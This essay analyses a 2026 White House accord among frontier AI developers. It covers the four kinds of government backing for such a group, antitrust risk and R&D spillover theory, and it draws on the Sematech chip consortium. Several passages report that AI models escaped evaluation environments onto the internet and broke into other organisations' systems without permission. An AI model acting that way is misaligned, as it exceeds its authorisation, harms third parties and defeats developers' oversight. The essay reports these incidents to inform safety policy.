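# Government-backed industry consortia and their effects on safety and competition in frontier AI

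## What government backing of an AI consortium means

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a short set of voluntary commitments on the safety of advanced AI. Most of the companies are frontier developers, meaning they train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached, while Nvidia mainly supplies chips that such models run on. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) notes that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general.

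Governments have often gathered rival firms into joint bodies, whether to catch up with a foreign industry, make a dangerous one safer, or spare it a regulator. The record of firms inside and outside those bodies is probably the best evidence of what the Accord will do. But governments backed those bodies in very different ways, so which lessons apply depends on exactly what backing the Accord has.

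The signing came after OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Trump told reporters that the document was "almost like a constitution", while *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as industry self-regulation made official. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president spoke the same day and praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

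Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive and one of the signatories, seems to have written the text. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, attributes the idea to him, citing an unnamed source who said he began thinking about a pact during a state dinner the week before. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, cites reports that he pitched it at the dinner and then drafted it. If that is right, the government's contribution was to host the meeting, add the president's signature and publish the result, and how significant that is depends on how "backing" is defined.

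### Four kinds of support

A government-backed consortium is a standing arrangement among competing firms that a government funds, convenes, legally protects or publicly endorses. A consortium can have any one of these kinds of support without the others.

The most visible form of government backing is money. When fourteen American chip makers formed a research consortium called Sematech in 1987 to recover ground they had lost to Japan, the US Defense Department paid about half the cost. Public money lets firms do work that none of them would pay for alone, and it gives officials a reason to ask what the government got in return.

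Convening means the government invites the companies and keeps the meetings going. This requires almost nothing from the government, but rivals who distrust each other may never meet without it. A company that proposes joint restraint on its own can look weak, or as if it wants to slow down whoever is ahead.

Legal protection is a statute or official ruling that lowers the legal risk of cooperating. Congress passed such a statute for joint research in 1984. It limited the damages that a venture would owe if a court found that it had harmed competition, provided the venture had already notified the government.

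A government publicly endorses particular firms when it names them as trusted, responsible or nationally important. The president gave at least this kind of backing by signing alongside six executives. Customers and investors may take the endorsement as a mark of quality, although no company had to pass a safety test to sign.

Lumping these forms of backing together as "government support" would make the historical comparison misleading. If Sematech's members did well because of the Defense Department's money, we could learn little from their record about a pact that comes with no such funding.

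Four other arrangements look similar from a distance:

- A trade association is a body that firms found and pay for themselves, usually to speak for them to the government. If officials stop attending its events, it carries on as before.
- A regulator can give orders and punish firms that disobey. Trump's June 2026 order on AI cybersecurity sits close to this border. It created review windows before a model's release, a tier of "trusted partners" and a clearinghouse for sharing software vulnerabilities, all voluntary, and it disclaimed any power to license models. Ropes & Gray's *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's note, contains the warning that this machinery could harden into something companies have to comply with in practice.
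- A procurement contract is a purchase. The government pays a company for something that it wants to use, and the obligations run between buyer and seller. Six companies with six such contracts owe each other nothing.
- In a nationalised project the government owns the work and directs it, even where private firms supply the staff. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the standard example.

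The forms of government backing overlap. A government could start by convening firms, then buy only from those that took part, and later write their practices into law. The firms' incentives would change at each step, so any description of the Accord is accurate only as of its date.

### The text and what it leaves open

The document also carries the title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It fills a single page, plus a page of signatures. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces nearly all of it. The signatories begin from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", and each then promises four layers of controls and audits:

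1. Internal controls. The company monitors the capabilities and alignment of its models (alignment is, roughly, whether a model does what its developers intend) during training and deployment. The areas include cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also ensures that its models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal checking team. The company gives a team of its own the power to ensure that the controls, monitoring and detection are working as intended, and that someone fixes whatever is not.
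3. An external auditor. An independent auditor or evaluator assesses the same thing from outside.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors. The committee oversees the other three layers, receives their reports and ensures that the company fixes the problems they find.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) connects the line about hacking to a series of disclosures by three of the signatories. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got out of evaluation environments onto the internet and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar testing incidents.

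Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the key phrase in the audit layer, "operating as intended". An auditor who follows that wording checks that a company's controls do what the company meant them to do, so a weak control that works as designed would pass. A stricter auditor could also ask whether the design is any good, but the company has not promised to hire one who will.

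Almost everything in the Accord is a promise by each company about its own conduct. The exception is an agreement to meet regularly and develop updated safety standards and best practices as models become more capable. That agreement makes the Accord a standing arrangement among competitors rather than six parallel pledges, so the history of consortia is relevant to it.

Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no enforcement mechanism in the announcement, so the pact itself does not penalize a company that breaks its commitments. Trump called the obligation "morally binding", and Zuckerberg told reporters that the pact was "a start". The signatories write that it may make sense, over time, to turn the steps into laws or regulations. The nearest thing to a sanction is a lawsuit by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection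 and competition agency, which can sue companies that deceive the public. A broken public promise can count as deception, but this route would be slow and uncertain, and it would depend on the commission's willingness to sue.

Two large companies stayed out. Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting and did not sign, as Stan reports.

### The task force and its dates

On the day of the signing, Trump spoke of naming about ten people to a committee that would "watch over the whole enterprise", according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Five days later he announced a "Super Intelligence Force". *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) names its leaders as the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the FTC. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The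 force would consult groups including AI companies, consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day countdown that ends in mid-February 2027. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that members also agreed at that meeting to commission a study of AI risk from the president's council of science advisers. It will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual-use applications, and the control and accountability of models. The task force is therefore supposed to work out how the government should handle AI as a whole, as well as look after the Accord.

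The September text contained no dates. The task force obtained some on 3 December, when its members met the signatories. (The White House statement on that meeting has SpaceX in place of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX.) Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out what each company agreed to do:

- By 31 December 2026, form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls.
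- By 31 January 2027, have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The wording commits the companies to less than the dates suggest. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies "will aim" to have the board committee meet. The minimum standards are "internal", so the companies could set six different minimums. Auditors also have no deadline for finishing any work. If a company hires its auditor on 31 December, the auditor will have one month before the board committee meets, so the first review of compliance may have little outside evidence.

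Still, dates make it possible to check whether a company has acted, which was impossible for most of the text in September. By early 2027, the public should be able to tell which companies have named an auditor, if those companies announce it. The task force can press companies repeatedly and embarrass any that fall behind, but it has no announced power to do more.

According to the White House, officials and companies at the December meeting also jointly "reiterated the government's assessment" that recent discoveries in cryptography by AI companies posed no immediate and widespread threat. This is a minor example of how a body for checking companies can also become a place where the government and the companies agree on what to tell the public.

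### The arrangements of 2023

The Accord has two direct predecessors, both from July 2023. On 21 July President Joe Biden brought seven companies to the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) contains eight promises. The companies would

- test their systems for security internally and externally before release, partly through independent experts;
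- share information on managing AI risks with each other and with governments, civil society and academia;
- invest in cybersecurity and in safeguards against insiders, to protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model);
- make it easy for outsiders to find and report vulnerabilities;
- develop ways, such as watermarks, for users to recognise AI-generated content;
- report publicly on their systems' capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses;
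- give priority to research on societal risks, including bias and threats to privacy;
- develop AI to help with major problems such as cancer and climate change.

Eight more companies, including Nvidia, made similar promises that September, according to The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord*. Of the six companies behind the Accord, all but xAI had therefore already made safety promises at the White House under the previous president.

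Several of the 2023 promises involved the public, researchers and other governments. Under the 2026 Accord, reports go to a committee of the company's own board, and the published layers don't require the company to show them to anyone else. However, the Accord covers training as well as the period before release, and it makes particular people inside the company responsible, which the earlier list did not. Because the companies kept the 2023 promises unevenly, it matters who can check the new ones.

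The second predecessor is the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced it within a week of the first White House commitments, as their own body for safety research and shared best practices. The Forum had no authority over anyone, so Infosecurity Magazine's headline about a body "to regulate AI" was inaccurate. The founders restricted membership to organisations that develop and deploy frontier models. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Members have funded the Forum, and philanthropists also contributed to a research fund that it set up in its first year.

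Sorted by the four kinds of support, the three arrangements look like this:

| Arrangement | Money | Convening | Legal protection | Public endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | No | Yes, for the announcements | No | Yes |
| Frontier Model Forum | No | No, the companies founded it | No | No formal endorsement |
| The Accord, 2026 | No | Yes, and continuing through the task force | No | Yes, with the president's signature |

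By the definition above, the Forum is a consortium with almost no government backing. The 2023 commitments had government backing but created no standing body. The Accord is new mainly because it combines a standing body with government backing, though that backing includes only the two kinds of support that cost a government little. On the day of the signing, Trump repeated his support for the rapid expansion of data centres. That policy is worth a great deal to the companies that signed, but builders that didn't sign also stand to gain from it.

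### What competition law forbids

The empty column for legal protection matters because the companies have promised to meet and agree on things, and agreements between rivals can violate competition law.

Competition law rests on the idea that firms should each decide for themselves what to sell, at what price and when, because customers benefit when every firm has to worry about what the others will do. The US Sherman Act of 1890 therefore prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and most other countries now have similar laws. Competitors may not agree on prices, divide up customers or territories, rig bids, or jointly limit output. In many circumstances, they also may not act together to exclude another firm. An informal, unwritten agreement counts too if someone can prove it.

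Competition law mostly allows a firm to make decisions by itself. If one AI company delays a model for three months because its safety tests went badly, it does not break competition law. But if six companies agree to the same delay, a court might treat the agreement as rivals restricting output, and a good motive would not necessarily protect them.

Much of what the Accord's signatories could do together carries far less legal risk than that. Rivals write technical standards all the time, and a shared method for testing whether a model can help to make a pathogen would probably raise few objections. American courts condemn a short list of practices, such as price fixing, without asking about their effects. They judge most other agreements by the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's harms to competition against its benefits. Even so, executives who meet to compare safety results may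 end up comparing launch dates too, since launch dates often depend on those results. A standard that only the largest companies can afford to meet may also keep smaller ones out of the market.

Duball quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying at the White House that the developers were "moving together as one". Huang meant this as reassurance about safety, but a competition lawyer could hear it as a description of competitors coordinating.

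The government's role in calling the meeting somewhat reduces the firms' antitrust risk. The FTC shares the enforcement of competition law with the Justice Department, and its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is a vice chair of the task force and attended the December meeting. It would be odd for the commission to sue over conduct that its chairman had watched and encouraged. But an official's presence does not bind the Justice Department or the next administration. State attorneys general can also sue, as can private parties, who can collect three times their losses if they win. Firms in this position often ask for an antitrust exemption, which is a law or official ruling that shields an agreement among competitors from competition law, but the Accord does not include one.

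### What to look for in the historical record

Evidence from earlier consortia can help answer three questions about a government-backed AI consortium. All three are harder than they look, mostly because governments tend to invite firms that are already ahead.

Capability concentration is a rise in the share of a field's technical ability that a few firms or one country hold. A change in market share after a consortium forms is weak evidence on its own that the consortium caused concentration, because leading firms often pull further ahead without any help. It is better to compare members with similar firms that stayed outside, or with the same industry in a country that had no consortium. The comparison should also measure what firms could make, since sales can rise for many other reasons. In the present case, this would mean tracking the gap between the signatories' best models and everyone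 else's from September 2026 onwards, and checking whether it grew faster than before.

A consortium has led to sharing if its members learned things from each other that they would otherwise have had to find out for themselves. When one firm's research benefits other firms that did not pay for it, economists call the benefit a spillover. A firm's effective research is all the research it can use, including what it pays for itself and what it gains from others. A consortium can increase effective research while its members spend less, because they stop duplicating each other's work. A falling research budget can therefore be a good or bad sign, depending on the technical results. A long list of meetings doesn't show that members shared safety information. I would want a more specific example, such as a company discovering how its model got out of a test environment and telling a rival, which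 then changed its controls.

Entrenchment is an advantage that lasts because of rules, status or access, even when a rival performs better. A firm that leads because its products are best is not entrenched, however large its lead. Evidence of entrenchment requires cases where an outsider had the better or cheaper product and lost anyway because buyers or officials favoured members. I doubt we will learn much from Microsoft and Amazon, which were present but did not sign, because both are so well established that few customers would hold a missing signature against them. A much more informative case would be a small developer that bids against a signatory for a hospital's contract and whose model does better on the hospital's own tests.

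## Whether joint research makes rivals share more

Rivals in a research consortium can share what they learn, and they can also agree on how much each will spend on research. Flamm and Wang, in *SEMATECH Revisited*, separate the two because firms can do either alone. Two chip makers could each promise to spend $50 million without sharing any results, or they could share all their results and set their budgets privately.

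The Accord's signatories have agreed to meet and develop common standards, which should involve some sharing, but they have not committed to any level of spending on safety research. Economic theory suggests that sharing without such a commitment is risky.

### When a joint budget raises spending

The standard model comes from d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*. Two firms sell the same product. They first choose how much research to do, then how much to produce. Each unit of research lowers a firm's own production cost by one and its rival's by β, the spillover rate, which runs from 0 (nothing leaks) to 1 (everything does). If x is the amount of research, then

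unit cost of firm i = A − xᵢ − βxⱼ

where A is the cost before any research. Research itself costs γx²/2, so each extra unit is more expensive than the last. The price is a − bQ, where Q is the two firms' total output.

Working backwards from the production stage, firm i's output is

qᵢ = [(a − A) + (2 − β)xᵢ + (2β − 1)xⱼ] / 3b

The term (2β − 1)xⱼ is the effect of the rival's research. In this market, a firm's output depends twice as much on its own cost as on its rival's. A unit of the rival's research lowers the firm's cost by β, which helps the firm by 2β, and lowers the rival's cost by one, which hurts the firm by one. The firm therefore gains from its rival's research only if β is greater than one half.

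Firms that set their research budgets separately ignore this effect on each other. If they set budgets jointly to maximise their combined profit, they take it into account. With a spillover rate above one half, each firm has been doing too little research from the pair's point of view, and they agree to do more. Below one half, research mainly takes sales from the other firm, so they agree to do less. In symbols, each firm's research is

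- with separate budgets, (a − A)(2 − β) / [4.5bγ − (2 − β)(1 + β)]
- with a joint budget, (a − A)(1 + β) / [4.5bγ − (1 + β)²]

and the two are equal when β is exactly one half. The threshold doesn't depend on there being only two firms. With six identical firms, the effect of one firm's research on another's output is still proportional to 2β − 1.

So far β has been fixed, so the model covers only coordination, but sharing information changes β. In an erratum to *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) name three things that determine it: the kind of research (general findings leak more than applied ones), the kind of product (standardised products make it easier to use others' results) and the contract between the firms. Perfect communication inside a consortium would raise β to 1.

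The table below puts numbers into the two formulas, with a = 20, A = 10, b = 1 and γ = 2. A firm's effective research is xᵢ + βxⱼ.

| Arrangement | β | Each firm's own research | Each firm's effective research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate budgets, little sharing | 0.2 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| Joint budget, little sharing | 0.2 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Separate budgets, full sharing | 1 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| Joint budget, full sharing | 1 | 4.0 | 8.0 |

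If two firms with separate budgets start sharing everything, each cuts its own research by almost half, because it can use the other's results for free. They end up with slightly less effective research than when they shared little. If they also agree on budgets, effective research more than doubles. Flamm and Wang report a similar pattern in later models, where a joint venture with agreed funding produces the most effective research and one without it the least. (In this example, a joint budget with little sharing does even worse.)

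When spillovers are large, customers do best in the model if the firms cooperate on research but compete on sales. Firms that cooperate on both do even more research, but they produce less and charge more.

These results depend on strong simplifications. The model assumes that research always works, that its only effect is to lower costs, and that every firm in the industry joins. D'Aspremont and Jacquemin call their analysis "very partial". I'd trust the model on the direction of an effect but not its size.

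### Fourteen chip makers in Austin

Sematech, the American chip consortium, combined both kinds of cooperation and is probably the most closely studied case of a government paying rivals to do research together.

American chip makers were in serious trouble by the mid-1980s. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, recalled in the National Research Council's *The U.S. Experience* that Japanese plants produced two to three times as many wafers as American plants in the same time with the same equipment. A Pentagon task force compared 25 semiconductor products and processes and found Japan ahead in 12 and the United States in five, according to *The SEMATECH Consortium's Start-up Activities* (1989), a review by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

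Fourteen companies, including Intel, IBM, Motorola, Texas Instruments and AT&T, incorporated Sematech in August 1987, partly to imitate a Japanese chip project. That December, Congress authorised the Defense Department to contribute. The department paid about $100 million a year, and the members had to provide at least half of the annual budget of roughly $200 million. Sematech could not sell chips, and members could still do any research they liked on their own.

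Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, report that each member paid dues of 1% of its semiconductor sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. The minimum and maximum favoured large firms, since a company with $50 million in sales would have paid 2% of them, while a company with $5 billion would have paid 0.3%. Members also had to give two years' notice before leaving. In the model's terms, the dues were a form of coordination, because no firm could join, contribute nothing and wait for the others' results.

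Member companies also lent Sematech about 220 of its 400 technical staff in Austin, Texas, for between six and 30 months each. A senior employee on loan told GAO that his company screened seven applicants for each one it sent to Sematech for an interview. Sematech promised not to permanently hire anyone on loan without the employer's agreement, which presumably made companies more willing to send good engineers. Several executives later said that Sematech's technology spread most easily through personal contact.

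Getting members to share what they already knew was harder. AT&T helped start up the production line in Austin by providing the manufacturing technology for one of its memory chips. But it considered the technology proprietary, so Sematech could not pass the detailed process data to the other 13 members. Sematech's chief operating officer told GAO that members would therefore gain nothing if the line's yield improved further. For the next phase, Sematech hired Hewlett-Packard to develop new test devices, on the understanding that every member would get the process data. Paying for new technology that all members could use was apparently easier than getting one member to share what it already had.

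Members did learn from each other in conversation, though. GAO's *Lessons Learned From SEMATECH* (1992) reports that many discovered they were "protecting similar trade secrets" and struggling with similar problems, and that they compared which fixes had worked and which had failed. Moore said that fear of antitrust law had previously kept chip companies from talking usefully except at certain conferences, and that the new openness saved them from duplicated work and dead ends. Neither source is neutral, since Moore's company was a founding member and GAO relied largely on members' accounts. Still, a firm that learns a rival has already tried a fix and failed is spared the expense of finding that out itself.

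An internal Sematech study in 1989 found that the consortium's members planned to buy less than 40% of the equipment for their advanced factories from American suppliers. Sematech began paying equipment makers to improve their machines, and by 1991 about 48% of its budget went to outside research, mainly through contracts with suppliers. David Mowery, an economist at Berkeley, described this at the National Research Council's symposium as a move from collaboration between rivals towards collaboration between customers and suppliers. The work was also fairly close to market, with about 80% of research funds going to projects expected to yield usable results within one to three years, according to *Models for an Ultraviolet-C Research and Development Consortium*.

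Rivals probably found this easier because a chip maker can help a supplier fix an unreliable machine without revealing its own manufacturing process, and everyone who buys the machine benefits.

Firms had little reason to pay dues if non-members could buy the same improved machines at the same time. Sematech at first made suppliers wait a year before selling non-members any equipment developed with its help. Suppliers and non-members objected strongly, and Sematech dropped the rule in 1991 because American equipment makers needed to sell worldwide. Members kept the right to order first, which put them roughly six to nine months ahead.

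Sematech also refused foreign-owned firms. Irwin and Klenow report that it turned down Hitachi's American subsidiary in 1988, and Flamm and Wang report that in the same year it rejected NEC, which had a plant in the United States. The barrier was fairly loose, since members could form any partnerships they liked outside the consortium. By 1992, Texas Instruments was developing memory chips with Hitachi.

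LSI Logic and Micron left Sematech in January 1992, and Harris left in January 1993. All three complained that the consortium had drifted from developing better manufacturing processes towards funding equipment companies. That shift had made cooperation easier for most members but less valuable to these three.

Federal funding ended by mutual agreement in fiscal 1996, after totaling about $850 million. The remaining members then paid more than they had before. Sematech had decided in 1995 to work with foreign companies on technology for larger silicon wafers, and in 1999 it became International Sematech, with eight American and five foreign members. Moore was disappointed that almost no new American companies had joined, although the number of chip companies had grown quickly.

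American chip makers recovered much of their market share during these years, and Sematech often gets some of the credit. Over the same period, the dollar fell, Washington negotiated a semiconductor trade agreement with Japan, and demand moved from memory chips towards microprocessors, where American firms were strong. Mowery added Japan's long economic slump and the arrival of large chip makers from other countries. The recovery is therefore very weak evidence of what Sematech did, and studies of its members are more useful.

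### What members did with their own budgets

Irwin and Klenow tested two explanations of why the firms had joined.

The "commitment" hypothesis is that firms do too little of the research that helps their rivals, and the consortium obliges them to do more. Members' total research spending should then rise, by at most the 1% of sales they paid in dues. The "sharing" hypothesis is that members had been duplicating each other's research, which the consortium now does once for everyone. Their total spending should then fall.

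The size of the fall depends on how useful the joint work is. Irwin and Klenow write a member's effective research as

effective research = own research + (1 + λ) × θ × total dues

where λ is the government's matching rate and θ is the value to one member of a dollar of joint research, compared with a dollar spent in its own laboratory.

Suppose 14 equal members each pay dues of 1% of their sales. Total dues equal 14% of one member's sales. The government matches them dollar for dollar, so λ = 1 and the joint budget equals 28% of one member's sales. This budget is worth 28θ% of sales to each member. A member that was content with its effective research before can therefore cut its own research by 28θ% of its sales. After dues, its total spending falls by (28θ − 1)% of its sales.

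If θ = 0.1, a dollar spent in Austin is worth ten cents of a member's own research. The member can then cut its own research by 2.8% of sales, and its total spending falls by 1.8% of sales. Joint research can be a poor substitute for a firm's own work and still save the firm money, because the firm pays for such a small part of it. The member breaks even when θ is about 0.036. Members had been spending about 10% of sales on research, so at θ = 0.36 they could have closed their own laboratories. They didn't, so θ must have been well below 0.36.

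Irwin and Klenow collected accounts for 71 American firms classified as semiconductor companies, including six Sematech members, for a total of 689 firm-years of data between 1970 and 1993. In the raw averages, members' research spending rose from 10.5% of sales before 1988 to 11.4% afterwards, but non-members' rose much more, from 7.4% to 11.3%. They then adjusted for each firm's usual level of research spending, its spending in the previous year, its age, and industry-wide conditions in each year.

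Irwin and Klenow estimated that joining Sematech, the US semiconductor consortium, lowered a firm's research spending by 1.0 to 1.8 percent of sales. Their best-known result, a fall of about $300 million a year, applies a typical estimate of 1.4 percent to members' 1991 sales of $20.7 billion. They concluded that the evidence favoured the "sharing" hypothesis, in which members spend less because they duplicate less research, over the "commitment" hypothesis, in which membership obliges them to spend more on research that benefits other firms.

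Irwin and Klenow's estimate could be wrong for two reasons. Their method compares members with non-members, so anything that raised non-members' research after 1988 would look like a cut by members. Firms also chose whether to join, and adjusting for a firm's usual level of research corrects for this only if the reason for joining was a stable feature of the firm. Irwin and Klenow also asked all 14 current and former members about their spending. Of the five that replied, three said membership had not changed their total research spending and two said it had allowed them to spend less.

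Their other results are weaker. Members' profits rose relative to non-members', which fits with savings on research, but the size of the rise depended heavily on whether they measured profit against sales or assets. They found no clear effect on investment, and the productivity figures were too volatile to be informative.

### The dispute over the $300 million

Flamm and Wang reworked the study and found problems in both the data and the interpretation.

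Many of the 71 firms were poor comparisons. Only 11, including all six members, were broad manufacturers of integrated circuits. Ten others designed chips without manufacturing them, and 12 were not directly involved in making semiconductors. The published results also contained errors. Two sets of columns had been swapped, and when Flamm and Wang reanalyzed the original data, an estimate printed as a fall of 1.04 points came out as a fall of 0.01. A second estimate, which gave larger firms more weight, was still a fall of 1.53 points.

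Flamm and Wang then kept only the firms that made or designed integrated circuits. With larger firms weighted more heavily, members' research spending fell by around 2% of sales in the long run. When they added 46 firms and extended the data to 1998, the weighted estimates of the long-run fall ranged from 4% to almost 9% of sales, with very large margins of error, although the extra data should have made them more precise. A fall of 9% of sales is hard to believe for firms that spent only around 11% of sales on research. When they used a method designed to remove a known statistical bias, they found no significant effect in any period. Flamm had earlier told the National Research Council's symposium that the difference between members and non-members was roughly zero.

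So members probably spent somewhat less on research than they otherwise would have, but I wouldn't rely on the $300 million figure.

The objections to the interpretation seem more important to me, because they would apply even if the number were exactly right:

- A fall in spending does not rule out commitment. In d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, firms that set budgets jointly spend less whenever β is below one half.
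- Sharing does not have to reduce spending. Irwin and Klenow's formula treats joint research as a replacement for a firm's own work, but it could also make that work more worthwhile. Say that a new product needs $60 million of preliminary research and $30 million of development, and would earn $80 million. No firm would attempt it alone. If two firms split the preliminary research, each spends $60 million in total and earns $80 million on its own version. Sharing has then raised research spending from nothing to $120 million.
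- Savings attract competitors. If sharing makes the industry more profitable, new firms may enter and do research of their own, which would offset some of the fall.

The second objection has some support from later theory. *The Allocation of Resources to Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D* models firms that do joint and private research at the same time, and in that model the two reinforce each other.

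Researchers also disagree about whether the government should pay. Irwin and Klenow argue that firms already have good reason to pool research that saves them money, so sharing doesn't justify a subsidy. In Reason's *No Thanks For Sharing*, Klenow said that Sematech "is not worth the government money put into it". Flamm and Wang reply that a subsidy may be justified even without spillovers, because an inventor often can't capture the full value of an invention that no rival copies.

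Irwin and Klenow's formula complicates their argument because it suggests that most of what members saved came from the government, and that the case for joining without a subsidy was much weaker. A fall in total spending of 1.4% of sales implies that θ was about 0.086. With the same θ but no matching money from the government, the saving shrinks to 0.2% of sales. This calculation is rough because the largest members paid less than 1% of their sales.

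Moore defended the subsidy by saying that Intel alone now paid more tax every quarter than the government had ever put into Sematech. That would be a strong argument if Sematech had caused Intel's success, but nobody has shown that it did.

Link, Teece and Finan (1996), in *Estimating the Benefits from Collaboration*, calculated the rate of return that member companies earned on a sample of projects completed by April 1993. Such estimates are rare. Link and Finan (1997), in *Quantifying the private returns to collaborative research*, attribute this to a belief among consortium managers and members that such an evaluation would lack rigour. A return calculated from completed projects may well overstate the programme's overall return, since projects that went badly are less likely to be in the sample. It also counts only the benefits to members, so it doesn't show whether the programme was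 worthwhile for the public.

The evidence on non-members is mixed. In a 1996 dissertation that Flamm and Wang describe, John Horrigan looked at how share prices moved when Sematech announced technical results. Members that both made and used chips, such as IBM and Hewlett-Packard, gained a lot, while members that only made chips, such as Intel, gained little. Non-members seemed to gain somewhat, which suggests that knowledge was reaching them. But executives at ten chip makers outside the consortium generally told GAO that their companies had received slight benefits at most. Most said their companies had stayed out mainly because they were too small to afford the dues.

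These findings may be compatible, because investors could reasonably expect better equipment to help the whole industry eventually, even if a small firm in 1992 was still waiting for it. Five of the ten executives did think Sematech was improving the American industry's position at least moderately.

Flamm and Wang are certain only that many members found Sematech worth paying for, because they kept paying after the subsidy ended. I agree that this is the best evidence in the literature. It shows that rivals can build something together that they value. But it covers only the firms that stayed, and by 1996 they were mostly buying better equipment from suppliers, which is different from sharing secrets with each other.

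### Which AI research spills over

What follows is inference from the model and from Sematech. The values of β are guesses.

A lot of safety research probably has a spillover rate well above one half. If one company works out how its model escaped from a test environment, a rival can read the explanation and check its own systems within days. The same goes for a good test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, or for a discovery that some training method makes models deceptive. Companies also benefit from their rivals' safety work even when they learn nothing from it, because a serious accident at one company could lead to public anger and new laws that affect all of them.

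Some safety work spills over to rivals much less. A monitor that reads one model's internal activity may be useless on another model, and a company's incident-response procedures may depend on how the company is organised.

The capability research that companies guard most closely probably has a low spillover rate. This would include the details of how they train a model, which data they use and how they run it cheaply on their own hardware. Broad ideas leak through publications and staff who change jobs. But a company that finds a better training method mostly uses it to win customers from its rivals, which is the case where β is below one half.

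If these guesses are right, companies that set their safety budgets jointly would spend more on safety, because each would take into account how much its work helps the others. Joint capability budgets would reduce spending, because each company would count the customers it takes from the others as a loss. Some people worried about AI would welcome an agreement on capability budgets, but it is also the more likely of the two to alarm a competition authority.

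If the companies instead pooled their safety results and left budgets alone, each would have a reason to cut its own safety research and rely on the others. The Accord sets up something uncomfortably close to this (the third row of the table). Sematech dealt with the problem through compulsory dues and a long notice period. An equivalent for AI might be to require each company to lend a minimum number of safety researchers to joint projects.

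Pooling capability results under a joint budget would fall in the fourth row, where research is most effective. A consortium built like Sematech but aimed at making models more capable could therefore speed up AI progress considerably. Anyone who cites Sematech as an example for AI should say which kind of research they want to pool.

The model fits safety research badly in two ways. First, it assumes that research pays for itself by lowering costs, but safety work often delays a product and customers may not notice the benefit, so even a joint budget could be small. Second, it treats duplicated work as waste, but a second team that independently tests the same AI system may catch something the first team missed. Some of the savings from sharing would therefore come from cutting useful checks.

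The companies' safety budgets alone would therefore not show whether sharing had worked. Even a rise in spending could be a good sign, since a company needs its own capable safety staff to use what its rivals find. A better measure would be whether the companies were finding and fixing more problems.

AT&T's behaviour suggests that AI companies will keep their training methods secret, though researchers may need to know them to reproduce another company's safety failure. The companies could get around this as Sematech did, by paying for new tests that they all own. Outside evaluators could also help, as equipment makers did in Austin. An evaluator that works for several companies can carry better methods from one to the next without revealing how any of them trains its models.

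Sematech's early rule against selling to non-members would be a bad one for the Accord to copy. A dangerous model from a company outside the Accord would be as dangerous as one from a member, so everyone is safer if outsiders get the safety results too. But if outsiders get everything for free, members have less reason to pay. The government covered half of Sematech's costs. The Accord comes with no government money, so its members would have to fund research that benefits competitors who contribute nothing.

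## Whether consortia concentrate technical capability

When joint research works, the participating firms can do more than they could have done alone. Whether this concentrates capability depends on which firms gain and whether we compare firms or countries.

Suppose an industry has three firms in country A and two in country B, and each firm's technical ability can be scored. The three firms in A form a consortium, and the two weaker ones nearly catch up with the leader.

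| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of country A's firms | 40, 10, 10 | 40, 30, 30 |
| Scores of country B's firms | 30, 10 | 30, 10 |
| Leading firm's share of all capability | 40% | 29% |
| Country A's share of all capability | 60% | 71% |

Capability is now less concentrated among firms but more concentrated among countries. Country A's competition authority might welcome the change, while country B's government might worry about it.

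Conversely, if a consortium draws on research from many countries but only one company ends up able to build the product, the field becomes far more concentrated among firms but perhaps no more concentrated among countries.

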